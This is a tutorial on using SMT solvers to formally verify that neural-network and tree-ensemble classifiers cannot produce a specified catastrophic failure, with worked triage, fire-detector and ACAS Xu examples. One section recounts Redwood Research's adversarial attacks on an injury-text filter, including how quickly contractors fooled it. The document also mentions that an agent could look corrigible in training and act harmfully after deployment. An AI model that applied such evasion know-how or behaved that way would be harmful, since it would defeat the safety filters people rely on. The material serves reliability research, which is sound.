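# Proving with SMT Solvers That a Classifier Cannot Produce a Specified Catastrophic Failure

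## Classifiers, solvers and what counts as a proof

Formal verification of a classifier means using a program to prove mathematically that the classifier never makes a particular error on any input in a stated set. The classifier might be a neural network that detects smoke in camera images, or a collection of decision trees that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Most of its errors are tolerable, but missing a wildfire or sending a critically ill patient home is not. Neither 99.9% accuracy nor a larger test set without such an error proves that the error cannot happen. Since about 2016, researchers have determined whether it can for some classifiers by using SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution.

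### Classifiers as arithmetic

A classifier takes a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, say, or a pulse and a blood pressure) and returns one label from a fixed set. It usually does this by computing scores. With two labels, such as "fire" and "no fire", it computes a single score and compares it with a decision threshold. With more labels, it computes a score for each and picks the label with the best score. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) writes the classifier as a function $\hat f:\mathbb{R}^n\to C$, which maps $n$ real numbers to one label in the finite set $C$. Training fits $\hat f$ to a finite list of examples labelled by people, so its label for any other input is an extrapolation.

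The threshold is part of the classifier. Lowering a fire detector's threshold reduces missed fires but increases false alarms, so a proof about the detector at one threshold may not hold at another.

Two kinds of classifier matter most for what follows. A ReLU network computes its scores in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

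$$V_i=\max(0,\;W_iV_{i-1}+B_i)$$

Here $V_i$ is the list of values in layer $i$, and training has fixed the weights $W_i$ and the constants $B_i$. ReLU is short for rectified linear unit. A unit is active if it passes its sum through and inactive if it outputs zero. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network is a linear function. The difficulty is that $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive.

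A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests ("pulse above 120?") that ends in a number, and a tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees or takes a vote. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the two common forms: random forests, whose trees are trained independently, and gradient boosted trees, where each new tree concentrates on the examples that the earlier trees got wrong. Since every test compares an input with a fixed number, the ensemble divides the input space into finitely many boxes and gives a constant output on each. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) relies on this property to check models of a kind of ground movement that earthquakes cause. Inspecting every box is possible in principle, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves. Most of these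 are contradictory, but enough can remain that *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) names combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle for large models.

Either way, the classifier is made of additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and case distinctions. An SMT solver can work with all of these.

### What an SMT solver does

An SMT solver takes a formula made of comparisons between unknowns, combined with "and", "or" and "not". It decides whether the formula has a satisfying assignment, which gives every unknown a value and makes the formula true. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where a "theory" fixes the meaning of symbols such as $+$ and $\le$. The most important theory here is linear real arithmetic, in which the unknowns are real numbers and can be multiplied only by constants.

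Take two formulas that differ in one number:

$$x+y\le 4,\quad x\ge 3,\quad y\ge 0$$
$$x+y\le 4,\quad x\ge 3,\quad y\ge 2$$

The solver returns SAT on the first, with an example such as $x=3$, $y=1$, and UNSAT on the second. Trying out values could not have justified the UNSAT verdict, because there are infinitely many pairs to try. The verdict is justified because adding $x\ge 3$ to $y\ge 2$ gives $x+y\ge 5$, which contradicts the first inequality.

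### Asking for the failure

An engineer wants to know whether a classifier avoids a specified error for every input in a region. Solvers are much better at finding one example than at confirming a statement about all inputs, so the engineer negates the claim and asks for an input in the region that causes the error. If the solver returns UNSAT, no such input exists and the original claim is true. People in this field therefore hope for UNSAT, though a newcomer might take it for bad news.

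Consider a made-up fire detector with two inputs, temperature $t$ and smoke density $m$, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has one ReLU unit, $h=\max(0,\,t+m-0.5)$, and raises the alarm when $h\ge 0.3$. The unacceptable error is silence in thick smoke. With "thick" meaning $m\ge 0.9$, the query is

$$0\le t\le 1,\quad 0.9\le m\le 1,\quad h=\max(0,\,t+m-0.5),\quad h<0.3.$$

The verdict is UNSAT because $t+m-0.5$ is never below 0.4. Relaxing "thick" to $m\ge 0.7$ changes the verdict to SAT. One example is $t=0$, $m=0.7$, a smoky fire on a very cold day, for which $h$ is only 0.2.

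This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Silence in thick smoke is the named failure event, an unacceptable combination of input and output specified before anyone runs the check. The range of $t$ and $m$ is the input region. The specification consists of that region and the condition the output must meet there. The cold-day input is a counterexample. An UNSAT verdict is a certificate, and it holds only for the classifier, region and failure event in the query. The certificate for $m\ge 0.9$ was correct, but the same detector was silent at $m=0.7$, outside that region.

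Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it, but accepting a certificate requires trusting the solver or checking a record of its reasoning. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding such queries for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids extremely long running times in the worst cases. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) note the same limit for trees in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*.

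### Sound, complete, or out of time

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns SAT or UNSAT. Soundness is essential when the error is catastrophic, because an unsound verifier could certify a detector that misses fires.

Many fast verifiers are deliberately incomplete. They track a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible value but may be too wide. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, a method that remembers only ranges will place $x-x$ between $-1$ and $1$, although it is always zero. If the range excludes the failure, the proof is valid, but if it includes the failure, the verifier has to return "unknown". *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) classifies AI2 and DeepPoly, two tools that bound a network's values this way, as sound but incomplete, and Reluplex and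 its successor Marabou as complete.

A complete solver is guaranteed to reach a verdict only if it has unlimited time, and users set limits. A solver that times out stops without a verdict, which is no evidence either way about whether the failure is possible. Katz and colleagues checked one property on 45 networks and got UNSAT for 41 of them, after roughly 110 hours of computation in total. The other four timed out, so the run did not show whether they were safe. A partial answer is sometimes available. When Veritas, the tree verifier that Devos and colleagues built, cannot finish, it reports upper and lower bounds on the quantity in question, and a bound may be enough to rule out the failure.

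A method can be sound in theory while its implementation is not. The method in *Reluplex* is sound and complete, but its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact fractions would have been far slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and reset the calculation when it grew too large, but they state that this raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness. One remedy is to have the solver export a record of its reasoning for a small separate program to check, which makes the certificate more trustworthy than an UNSAT answer alone. In the $x+y$ example, the whole record would be "add these three inequalities", and the checker would need only exact arithmetic to confirm that they contradict each other. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proposes records of this type for networks, with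 a checker whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the record.

### Testing some inputs, proving all of them

Testing runs the classifier on a finite sample of inputs. It takes little compute and works on a classifier of any size, and if the sample resembles real use, it estimates how often errors happen. Testing is enough to find common errors. In the toy detector with $m\ge 0.7$, the failing inputs fill one sixtieth of the region, so random tests would find one quickly.

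Testing can miss rare failures when there are many input dimensions. Before neural networks were introduced, engineers had tested the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The networks that later stood in for the system take five continuous inputs each, and an even grid of 1.5 million points in five dimensions has only about seventeen values per dimension. The comparison is rough because each encounter contains many points, but multiplying the points by a thousand would only quadruple the number of values per dimension. Katz and colleagues concluded that the simulations could not show that faulty behaviour was absent. An UNSAT verdict also covers the inputs between the grid points.

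A counterexample from the solver doesn't show how often that input occurs in practice, which could be once in a century or every afternoon. The solver also analyzes only the classifier, whereas a flight test exercises the sensors and the aircraft too.

### From image classifiers to aircraft

Researchers applied SMT solvers to neural networks before the rise of deep learning. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella replaced a network's smooth activation functions with straight segments. Their method could handle networks with at most 20 hidden units.

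In 2016, Huang and colleagues applied their tool, DLV, to image classifiers of realistic size. DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver from Microsoft. The user picks an image, a region around it in which every image should get the same label (a specification known as local robustness), and a family of manipulations such as scratches or changes of camera angle. DLV then reduces the region to a finite set of points and searches them exhaustively, working through the network layer by layer. The researchers ran it on networks for handwritten digits, small colour photographs, German traffic signs and the thousand-class ImageNet collection.

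Katz and colleagues objected to using a finite set of points, because an UNSAT verdict then depends on the assumption that the points faithfully represent the continuous region they came from. Huang and colleagues' defence is that digital images are discrete, since each pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. This defence is fair for the pixels but weaker for the deeper layers, where the values are real numbers and where much of DLV's search takes place.

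*Reluplex* (2017) avoided the discretisation. It extended a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to treat $\max(0,x)$ as a basic operation and postpone most of the case distinctions. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the general SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The advice with the lowest score is chosen, so the network is a classifier with five labels. An obvious failure is to output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues wrote two properties excluding this failure in different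 situations and checked each on 42 networks. Every verdict was UNSAT, a result that simulation could not have supplied. They also checked for inconsistent advice when the vertical separation is large, and found a counterexample in one network. Simulations had already hinted at that fault, so the solver mainly confirmed a suspicion.

Other groups applied the same approach to tree ensembles. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* reports that one early SMT-based check often took more than ten minutes for an ensemble of 100 trees.

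### The family of methods in 2026

SMT solving is now one approach among several. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed experiments published between 2020 and mid-2025. They kept 46 of the 916 papers they found and sorted them into eight families. The number of studies described under each family is as follows.

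| Family | Studies | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 12 | Pushes a whole set of inputs through the network and bounds the outputs |
| SMT-based verification | 11 | Writes network and failure as a formula and searches for a satisfying assignment |
| Model checking | 9 | Builds a simplified model of the system and explores its states |
| Runtime verification | 7 | Monitors the running system against a formal rule |
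| Integer linear programming | 4 | Poses the failure query as linear inequalities with some whole-number unknowns |
| Shielding | 1 | Replaces an unsafe action before the system carries it out |
| Control barrier functions | 1 | Scores states for safety and permits only actions that keep the score high enough |
| Risk verification | 1 | Estimates from many runs how bad the worst violations are likely to be |

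Of the 46 studies, 27 use reachability, SMT or integer programming. These methods are mostly used to determine, before the classifier goes into use, whether any input in a region produces the failure, which is the question here. Five of the eleven SMT studies use Marabou. The counts are a poor guide to the size of the field because Newcomb and Ochoa left out preprints and security research, and included only papers that mentioned testing or traditional verification. Their list of applications includes no tree ensembles, despite the work on trees described above.

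They found that the networks studied are small or medium-sized, and that large language models remain a gap in the research. Many of the evaluations use narrow benchmarks that nobody has validated in real use. Nearly all the methods check a classifier after training and feed little back into the training process. Only seven of the 46 papers explicitly discuss their own limitations, which is a weakness in research whose main appeal is its rigour.

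The tools are still developing. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the Reluplex algorithm to verify convolutional networks, the type most common in image recognition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a yearly contest between verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run every entrant's tool themselves on the same rented hardware, with networks and specifications in standard file formats, so claims about a tool's speed and scale no longer depend only on its developers' own reports.

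## What makes a classifier's error catastrophic

Someone must specify an error before a solver can rule it out. An error is catastrophic if a single occurrence is unacceptable, however well the classifier does otherwise. That judgement depends on how people will use the output and can't be made from the classifier alone.

### Ordinary, costly and catastrophic errors

Two made-up triage classifiers sort the same 100,000 emergency patients into "admit" and "send home". Classifier A makes 1,000 errors: it admits 995 patients who could have gone home and sends 5 critically ill patients home. Classifier B makes 4,000 errors, all of them needless admissions. A is more accurate, at 99% against B's 96%.

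The hospital might weight these errors by severity, with a penalty of 1 for a needless admission and 500 for sending a critically ill patient home. A's total penalty is then $995+5\times 500=3{,}495$ and B's is 4,000, so A is still better. If the penalty for sending a critically ill patient home rises to 1,000, A's total is 5,995 and B is better, but B would be worse again if it made 6,000 needless admissions. An error with a finite penalty is harmful but not catastrophic, because enough improvement elsewhere can offset it.

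A catastrophic error has no price. Let $K$ be the set of pairs $(x,y)$ of input and label that nobody will accept, and let $R$ be the input region. The classifier $\hat f$ must satisfy

$$(x,\hat f(x))\notin K\quad\text{for every }x\in R.$$

Accuracy and cost matter only for choosing among classifiers that meet this requirement. In the example, $K$ pairs every critically ill patient with "send home". Classifier A has already failed, while B has not failed on these 100,000 patients but might on others in $R$. A classifier that admits everyone would have a poor average score but would never make the catastrophic error.

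The severity of an error also depends on the system around the classifier. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a wrong label can cause a catastrophic failure when it spreads through that system. A car that is unsure of a road sign can consult GPS data or alert the driver, so a misreading that is an ordinary error in that car could be catastrophic in one without these fallbacks.

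### Christiano's model

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, generalized this separation in *Learning with catastrophes*, a 2016 essay reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019. In his model, a learning agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. Supervised learning is the special case in which a transcript consists of one input and one label, so a classifier is an agent that makes one decision per episode.

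During training, the developers can consult an oracle, such as a human analyst, who judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. They can also submit invented transcripts, which lets them look for catastrophes before the agent has acted in the world. After deployment there is no time to consult the oracle, and one catastrophic transcript means the agent has failed.

Christiano keeps the oracle's verdict separate from the reward. He scores a learning method by its probability of catastrophic failure and by its total reward assuming none occurs. The aim is to do about as well as the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision. He assumes at least one such policy exists, whatever the environment does.

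A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we can fairly expect the agent to handle them. In a specification, the bad decision becomes the condition on the output, and plausibility becomes the input region. For example, a fire detector that stays silent on a pattern of pixels no camera could produce has not made a catastrophic error.

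If the oracle answered unlimited questions, the developers could search every possible environment for catastrophic transcripts, add any they found to the training data with a reward of $-1$, and repeat until they found none. Christiano objects to his own procedure because the search takes exponential time. For a classifier, an environment is an input, and an SMT solver carries out this search over a stated region. The search still takes exponential time in the worst case, and someone first has to replace the oracle with a formula.

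In the comments, the researcher Rohin Shah doubted that anyone needs to explicitly aim to avoid catastrophes. He thought that even a low-capability agent would know enough to avoid them in practice if it were corrigible (roughly, willing to cooperate with people's efforts to oversee and correct it). Wei Dai replied with Christiano's argument that a guarantee of good average performance on training data is not enough, because a system may still fail badly on new inputs or with small probability. On Dai's reading, an agent could look corrigible in training and behave harmfully after deployment, so explicit work on avoiding catastrophes may be necessary to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Shah found this persuasive.

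Shah's original position is even weaker for the classifiers discussed here. A network that detects smoke contains no information about what fires do to people. Training adjusts it to match labels, and a missed fire counts the same as any other error unless someone gives it more weight.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Some classifiers do not need such a proof. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A spam filter fits this definition. When spammers change their methods, some messages get through, but the operators retrain the filter and the total damage stays small.

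The formal version has three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one decision can make to expected utility, $k$ the delay before a retrained model comes into use, and $T$ the number of decisions. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an ideal system's by no more than

$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. Since $\sqrt T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

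Whether this goal is worth having depends on $\rho$. With $k$ and the constant set to 1, the goal permits a shortfall of $1{,}000\rho$ over a million decisions. That is an excellent result if $\rho$ is the nuisance of one spam message, but if $\rho$ is a death, a system can meet the goal and still do harm equivalent to a thousand deaths.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one with both a measure of average performance and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment.

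### The argument for proof

The argument that high-stakes classifiers need proof, and that testing will not do, has three premises:

1. A single occurrence of the failure is unacceptable.
2. The inputs that the classifier receives in use differ from those in the test.
3. Passing a test only puts an upper bound on how often the failure occurs.

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the classifier fails at an unknown rate $p$, and that we draw $n$ test inputs at random from the same source as the real ones. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

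$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or about 300 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may well be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to distinguish between the two rates at that confidence level.

Better assurance soon requires many more tests. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. To be 95% sure that the rate is low enough for a 95% chance of no failure in a million decisions, we would need about 58 million such tests, or 58 for every decision. Random testing is also less informative when dangerous inputs are rare. If 2.4% of inputs are dangerous, 10,000 random tests include about 240 dangerous ones, and a classifier that catches all of them could still miss one in 80 dangerous inputs overall.

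DeepMind (2019) pointed out that the standard practice of training on one set of data and testing on another reveals only average performance. Testing amounts to a proof if it covers every possible input, which is feasible for a classifier with ten yes-or-no features because it has only 1,024 possible inputs. Statisticians can also measure rare failures with fewer samples by concentrating the samples near those failures, which Ziegler and colleagues suggest for future work, but this still gives a failure rate rather than a proof.

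On the second premise, Khokhar and colleagues describe three ways in which real inputs differ from test data: anomalies unlike anything in the training set, deliberate attacks, and changes in the environment over time. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* argues that if developers train a model by merely including acceptable behaviour in the average score, any guarantee they get no longer holds once deployment inputs differ from training inputs. Even a correctly measured error rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who chooses the inputs.

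The premise does not always hold. In a factory where the lighting and parts never change, an error rate measured on a random sample still applies in use. The premise is also a weaker argument for proof than it first appears. A certificate covers every input in its region, however often each occurs, so a shift within the region does not affect the guarantee. But if the shift takes inputs outside the region, as thinner smoke did for the toy fire detector, neither the certificate nor the test result applies to them.

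The first premise is rarely true as stated. Khokhar and colleagues describe the usual engineering requirement for a critical system as a probability of failure below a specific threshold, which need not be zero. Taken literally, the premise would also rule out relying on cameras and thermometers, since no solver can prove that they will work. It is more defensible to say that the acceptable failure rate is far below what testing can establish. If a hospital tolerates one failure in 1,000, 3,000 random tests without a failure are enough and a proof is unnecessary. If it tolerates only one in a billion, it would need 3 billion such tests, which makes a strong case for proof.

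The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that someone can write the failure as a condition on the classifier's inputs and outputs. The solver needs that condition to check whether the failure is possible.

### A named event without a formula

Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied a failure for which this assumption is false. A language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate exceeded a threshold. The catastrophic failure was letting through a sentence that introduced an injury.

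Human labellers decided what counted as injurious. Their rule covered any new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, "according to the most natural interpretation of the text". It also covered illness, death, and revelations that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed.

The researchers trained a baseline classifier and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

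They also set the threshold very low. The final classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than a 0.18% chance of being injurious, and so it rejected about a quarter of harmless ones. This reduced quality surprisingly little. Raters preferred the filtered text to the unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. However, a story can continue in many ways, so another sentence can replace a rejected one. A triage classifier that rejected a quarter of its correct answers would hardly be practical.

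To measure reliability, the team collected 100,033 fresh passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these. The estimated failure rate of the whole system was 30 per million outputs with the baseline classifier and 22 with the final one, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely and both included zero. Even with more than 200,000 human labels, the team could not tell whether the extra training had helped on ordinary text.

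The attacks showed more clearly that the final classifier was harder to fool than the baseline, though contractors could still defeat it in under an hour on average. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes to defeat the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to defeat the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Daniel Ziegler wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as the team could tell. A colleague found a passage in about 40 minutes of searching in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' attacks. But he did not think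 the project had shown adversarial training to be hopeless, because poor choices in the training process could explain the result.

One commenter, Quintin Pope, reported that GPT-3 spotted the injury in this passage when he prompted it to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model, and that the test is how easily someone can find a failure in a given model by attacking that model. Thomas is right, and this is why we want a proof. A solver searches the whole region, so its result does not depend on an attacker's ingenuity.

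No solver could have checked Redwood's classifier for this failure, even with unlimited computing power. The output half of the specification is simply that the score is at most 0.0018. The input half would have to be a formula true of exactly those passages that describe an injury, and nobody has one. Substituting a second model for the formula would not help, because if that model recognised injuries more reliably, Redwood should have used it as the filter. People did not always agree either. Two labellers gave different answers on 391 of the random passages, nearly 200 times the number that the final classifier missed, and on 10.2% of the adversarial ones.

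The team had chosen such a task on purpose. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler argued that research must eventually deal with tasks that nobody can formally specify. He also regretted that the team had defined injury so broadly, because this filled the evaluation with ambiguous cases. He said he would now define the true catastrophe narrowly and use a broader definition during training as a safety margin.

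Redwood next moved towards simpler tasks in which a program can check automatically whether the failure has occurred. The team did this to get faster feedback and did not announce any plan to use solvers. Formal verification researchers have mostly studied failures that can be written as a formula.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some failures are easier to define than injury in fiction but still hard to express as a set of forbidden pairs, sometimes because a label can be harmful only in context. One of Redwood's adversarial passages ends with "It's your only one!", which seems harmless without the earlier lines, which show that the speaker means a hand. Redwood's classifier received those lines as input, so the definition could take them into account. But a triage classifier that receives only pulse and temperature gives the same answer for two patients with the same readings, even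 if one lives with a nurse and the other lives alone. If "send home" is catastrophic only for the one who lives alone, no condition on the classifier's inputs can separate the two cases.

The hospital could add the missing fact as an input, or it could forbid "send home" for those readings in every context, which replaces $K$ with a larger set $K'$. The larger set is logically safe because an UNSAT verdict for $K'$ also rules out everything in $K$. But the hospital will admit more people needlessly, and the solver may return counterexamples that would have harmed nobody.

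A failure made of many small errors doesn't fit the definition. Suppose that a screening program slightly underestimates the risk for one group of patients, so that each gets an appointment a few days late, and over ten years many of them die. No single decision was unacceptable, so no pair belongs in $K$. Christiano acknowledged this kind of danger in his essay on low stakes, describing a situation that deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people cannot understand. Random testing suits this case better than a solver does because it detects frequent errors well, but it works only if someone can recognise each small error as an error.

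Other events, such as "the patient died within a week of going home", can be identified only by their consequences, which are not in the classifier's input. Shah raised the underlying problem in his comments on *Learning with catastrophes*. If the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any catastrophic outcome there is an environment that produces it whatever the agent does, so Christiano's assumption that some policy is always safe must be false. Shah concluded that we must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's action as well. He also agreed with the commenter rmoehn that the oracle has to decide whether the agent was accountable, and that the essay should have said so.

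Before a solver can check for a fatal error, someone has to replace the patient's death with signs that made it foreseeable, such as an oxygen saturation below 85% together with the label "send home". The certificate then covers only that combination. Patients with normal readings may still be sent home and die, and whether this undermines the certificate depends on how well doctors chose the signs.

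Finally, the choice of $K$ affects the balance between missed detections and false alarms. If $K$ contains only missed fires, a detector that sounds constantly meets the specification. Ziegler made the same observation about a text filter that labels everything unsafe, so his team measured output quality separately, as Christiano's model requires.

False alarms can also be catastrophic. Khokhar and colleagues compare what happens in different vehicles when a classifier declines to answer. A car can brake, and a train can stop after several cycles without a valid signal. Stopping is only an inconvenience on a railway, but shutting down an aircraft in flight could cause a crash.

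An engineer can put both errors into $K$ as long as the conditions for alarm and silence don't overlap. For the toy fire detector, we might require an alarm when smoke density $m$ is at least 0.9, require silence when it is at most 0.1, and allow either output in between. The detector meets the first requirement but violates the second, because at $t=1$ and $m=0$, a very hot day with no smoke, $h$ is 0.5 and the alarm sounds. A detector that ignored temperature and sounded the alarm at $m\ge 0.5$ would meet both.

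## Writing the failure as a constraint

A solver can search only for a failure that someone has expressed in terms of the numbers the classifier reads and computes. Let $D$ be the input region, and let $\mathrm{Bad}(x,y)$ be a formula that is true of exactly the unacceptable combinations of an input $x$ and an output $y$. The general query is whether

$$\exists x\in D:\ \mathrm{Bad}(x,f(x)),$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, meaning either its label or the scores behind the label. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) splits $\mathrm{Bad}$ into a condition on the input and an "unsafe" condition on the output, which is how engineers usually write it.

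For ReLU networks, linear real arithmetic, which allows multiplication only by constants, is a safe language for these conditions. Bollig (2026) shows in *Verification of Neural Networks* how to translate any ReLU network into this language, so in principle an algorithm can always settle the query. A rule about the ratio of pulse $p$ to blood pressure $b$ can be written in it, because $p/b\ge 1$ means the same as $p\ge b$ when $b$ is positive. A rule about body mass index can't, because the index divides weight by the square of height.

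The condition for outputting a label can also be written as a set of comparisons. If the classifier outputs the label with the highest score, it can output label $c$ only when $y_c\ge y_j$ for every other label $j$. When scores tie for highest, the label depends on how the software breaks ties, so the cautious choice is to count a tie as a failure.

### A complete query

Consider a made-up triage classifier with two inputs, oxygen deficit $x_1$ and heart-rate excess $x_2$, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one score:

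$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-0.5x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-0.5),\qquad s=h_1-0.6h_2.$$

It admits the patient if $s\ge 0.2$ and otherwise sends the patient home. The named failure event is "sent home although $x_1$ is at least 0.8". The full formula is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&0\le x_1\le 1\;\wedge\;0\le x_2\le 1\;\wedge\;x_1\ge 0.8\\
&\wedge\;z_1=x_1-0.5x_2\;\wedge\;\big((z_1\le 0\wedge h_1=0)\vee(z_1>0\wedge h_1=z_1)\big)\\
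&\wedge\;z_2=x_2-0.5\;\wedge\;\big((z_2\le 0\wedge h_2=0)\vee(z_2>0\wedge h_2=z_2)\big)\\
&\wedge\;s=h_1-0.6h_2\;\wedge\;s<0.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line gives the input region and the condition that makes "home" unacceptable. The next two lines describe each ReLU unit using Bollig's two cases, inactive and active. The last line computes the score and requires the label "home". A patient with $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.2$ gives $h_1=0.8$, $h_2=0$ and $s=0.8$, so the classifier admits them and they don't satisfy the formula. The solver has to determine whether any other patient in the region does.

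Engineers rarely write out the network's arithmetic by hand. In VNN-LIB, the query format that the yearly verification competition uses, the network stays in its own file and the query contains only the conditions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version of the format. Apart from a line with the version number, the triage query would look like this:

```
(declare-network triage
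  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (< S[0] 0.2))
```

The word `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network will use floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues require the engineer to state this simplification explicitly because it can make the result unsound.

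### Forbidden labels and forbidden orderings

The simplest failure is a label that must never appear. A hospital without a children's ward, for instance, might forbid the label "children's ward" for every patient:

$$\exists x\in D:\ f(x)=c.$$

More often, a label $c$ is unacceptable only when the input meets a condition $P$:

$$\exists x\in D:\ P(x)\wedge f(x)=c.$$

The triage query has this form, with $x_1\ge 0.8$ as $P$ and "home" as $c$. The solver joins $D$ and $P$ with "and", so moving a condition from one to the other doesn't change the verdict. Writing them separately is still useful, because $D$ is a claim about which inputs can occur and $P$ is a judgement about when the label does harm.

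*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) defines a small specification language for rules of this type. A safe-ordering constraint is a pair $\langle P,Q\rangle$, where $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ combines score comparisons, such as $y_i<y_j$, using "and" and "or". The classifier satisfies the constraint if $Q$ holds whenever $P$ does, so the failure to search for is an input $x$ that satisfies $P(x)\wedge\neg Q(f(x))$.

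Their main example comes from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not be the top advice:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P\equiv\;&1500\le\rho\le 1800\;\wedge\;-0.06\le\theta\le 0.06\;\wedge\;\psi\ge 3.10\\
&\wedge\;v_{own}\ge 980\;\wedge\;v_{int}\ge 960\\
Q\equiv\;&y_0<y_1\;\vee\;y_0<y_2\;\vee\;y_0<y_3\;\vee\;y_0<y_4
\end{aligned}
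$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, $\theta$ is its direction from our own aircraft in radians, and $\psi$ is the angle between the two headings, which is close to 180 degrees when the aircraft fly towards each other. The two $v$ terms are the speeds, and $y_0$ is the score for "clear of conflict". Leino and colleagues choose the output with the highest score, reversing the convention of the original networks. Negating $Q$ gives the failure, in which $y_0$ is at least as high as all four other scores. The rule does not specify which of the four turns is right, so the network has to learn that from examples.

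A constraint can also restrict scores below the top one. Another ACAS Xu rule forbids giving "clear of conflict" the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. If the network outputs scores of 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, its choice of label 1 may well be correct, but the output violates the rule because the score for "clear of conflict", $y_0=100$, is the lowest. Leino and colleagues care about the whole ordering because ACAS Xu's sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible states of the two aircraft, weights each score by the probability of the state, and picks the advice with the highest total.

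This motivation also shows a limit of the language. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that the scores for "clear of conflict", "left" and "right" are $(5,9,0)$ in one state and $(5,0,9)$ in the other. "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score in either state, but its average score is 5, while each turn averages 4.5. The network therefore satisfies the ordering constraint at both inputs, but the system still gives the forbidden advice.

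Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties fit the language. The tenth compares a score with a constant. Leino and colleagues leave such comparisons out of the language because the absolute size of a score often means little. We can still fit a classifier that has one score and a threshold by adding a second output fixed at the threshold. For the triage classifier, we fix this output at 0.2 and compare $s$ with it. Leino and colleagues also accept any $P$ that a program can evaluate on a given input, which is enough to correct outputs at run time, but a solver needs $P$ as a formula.

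### Failures that involve two inputs

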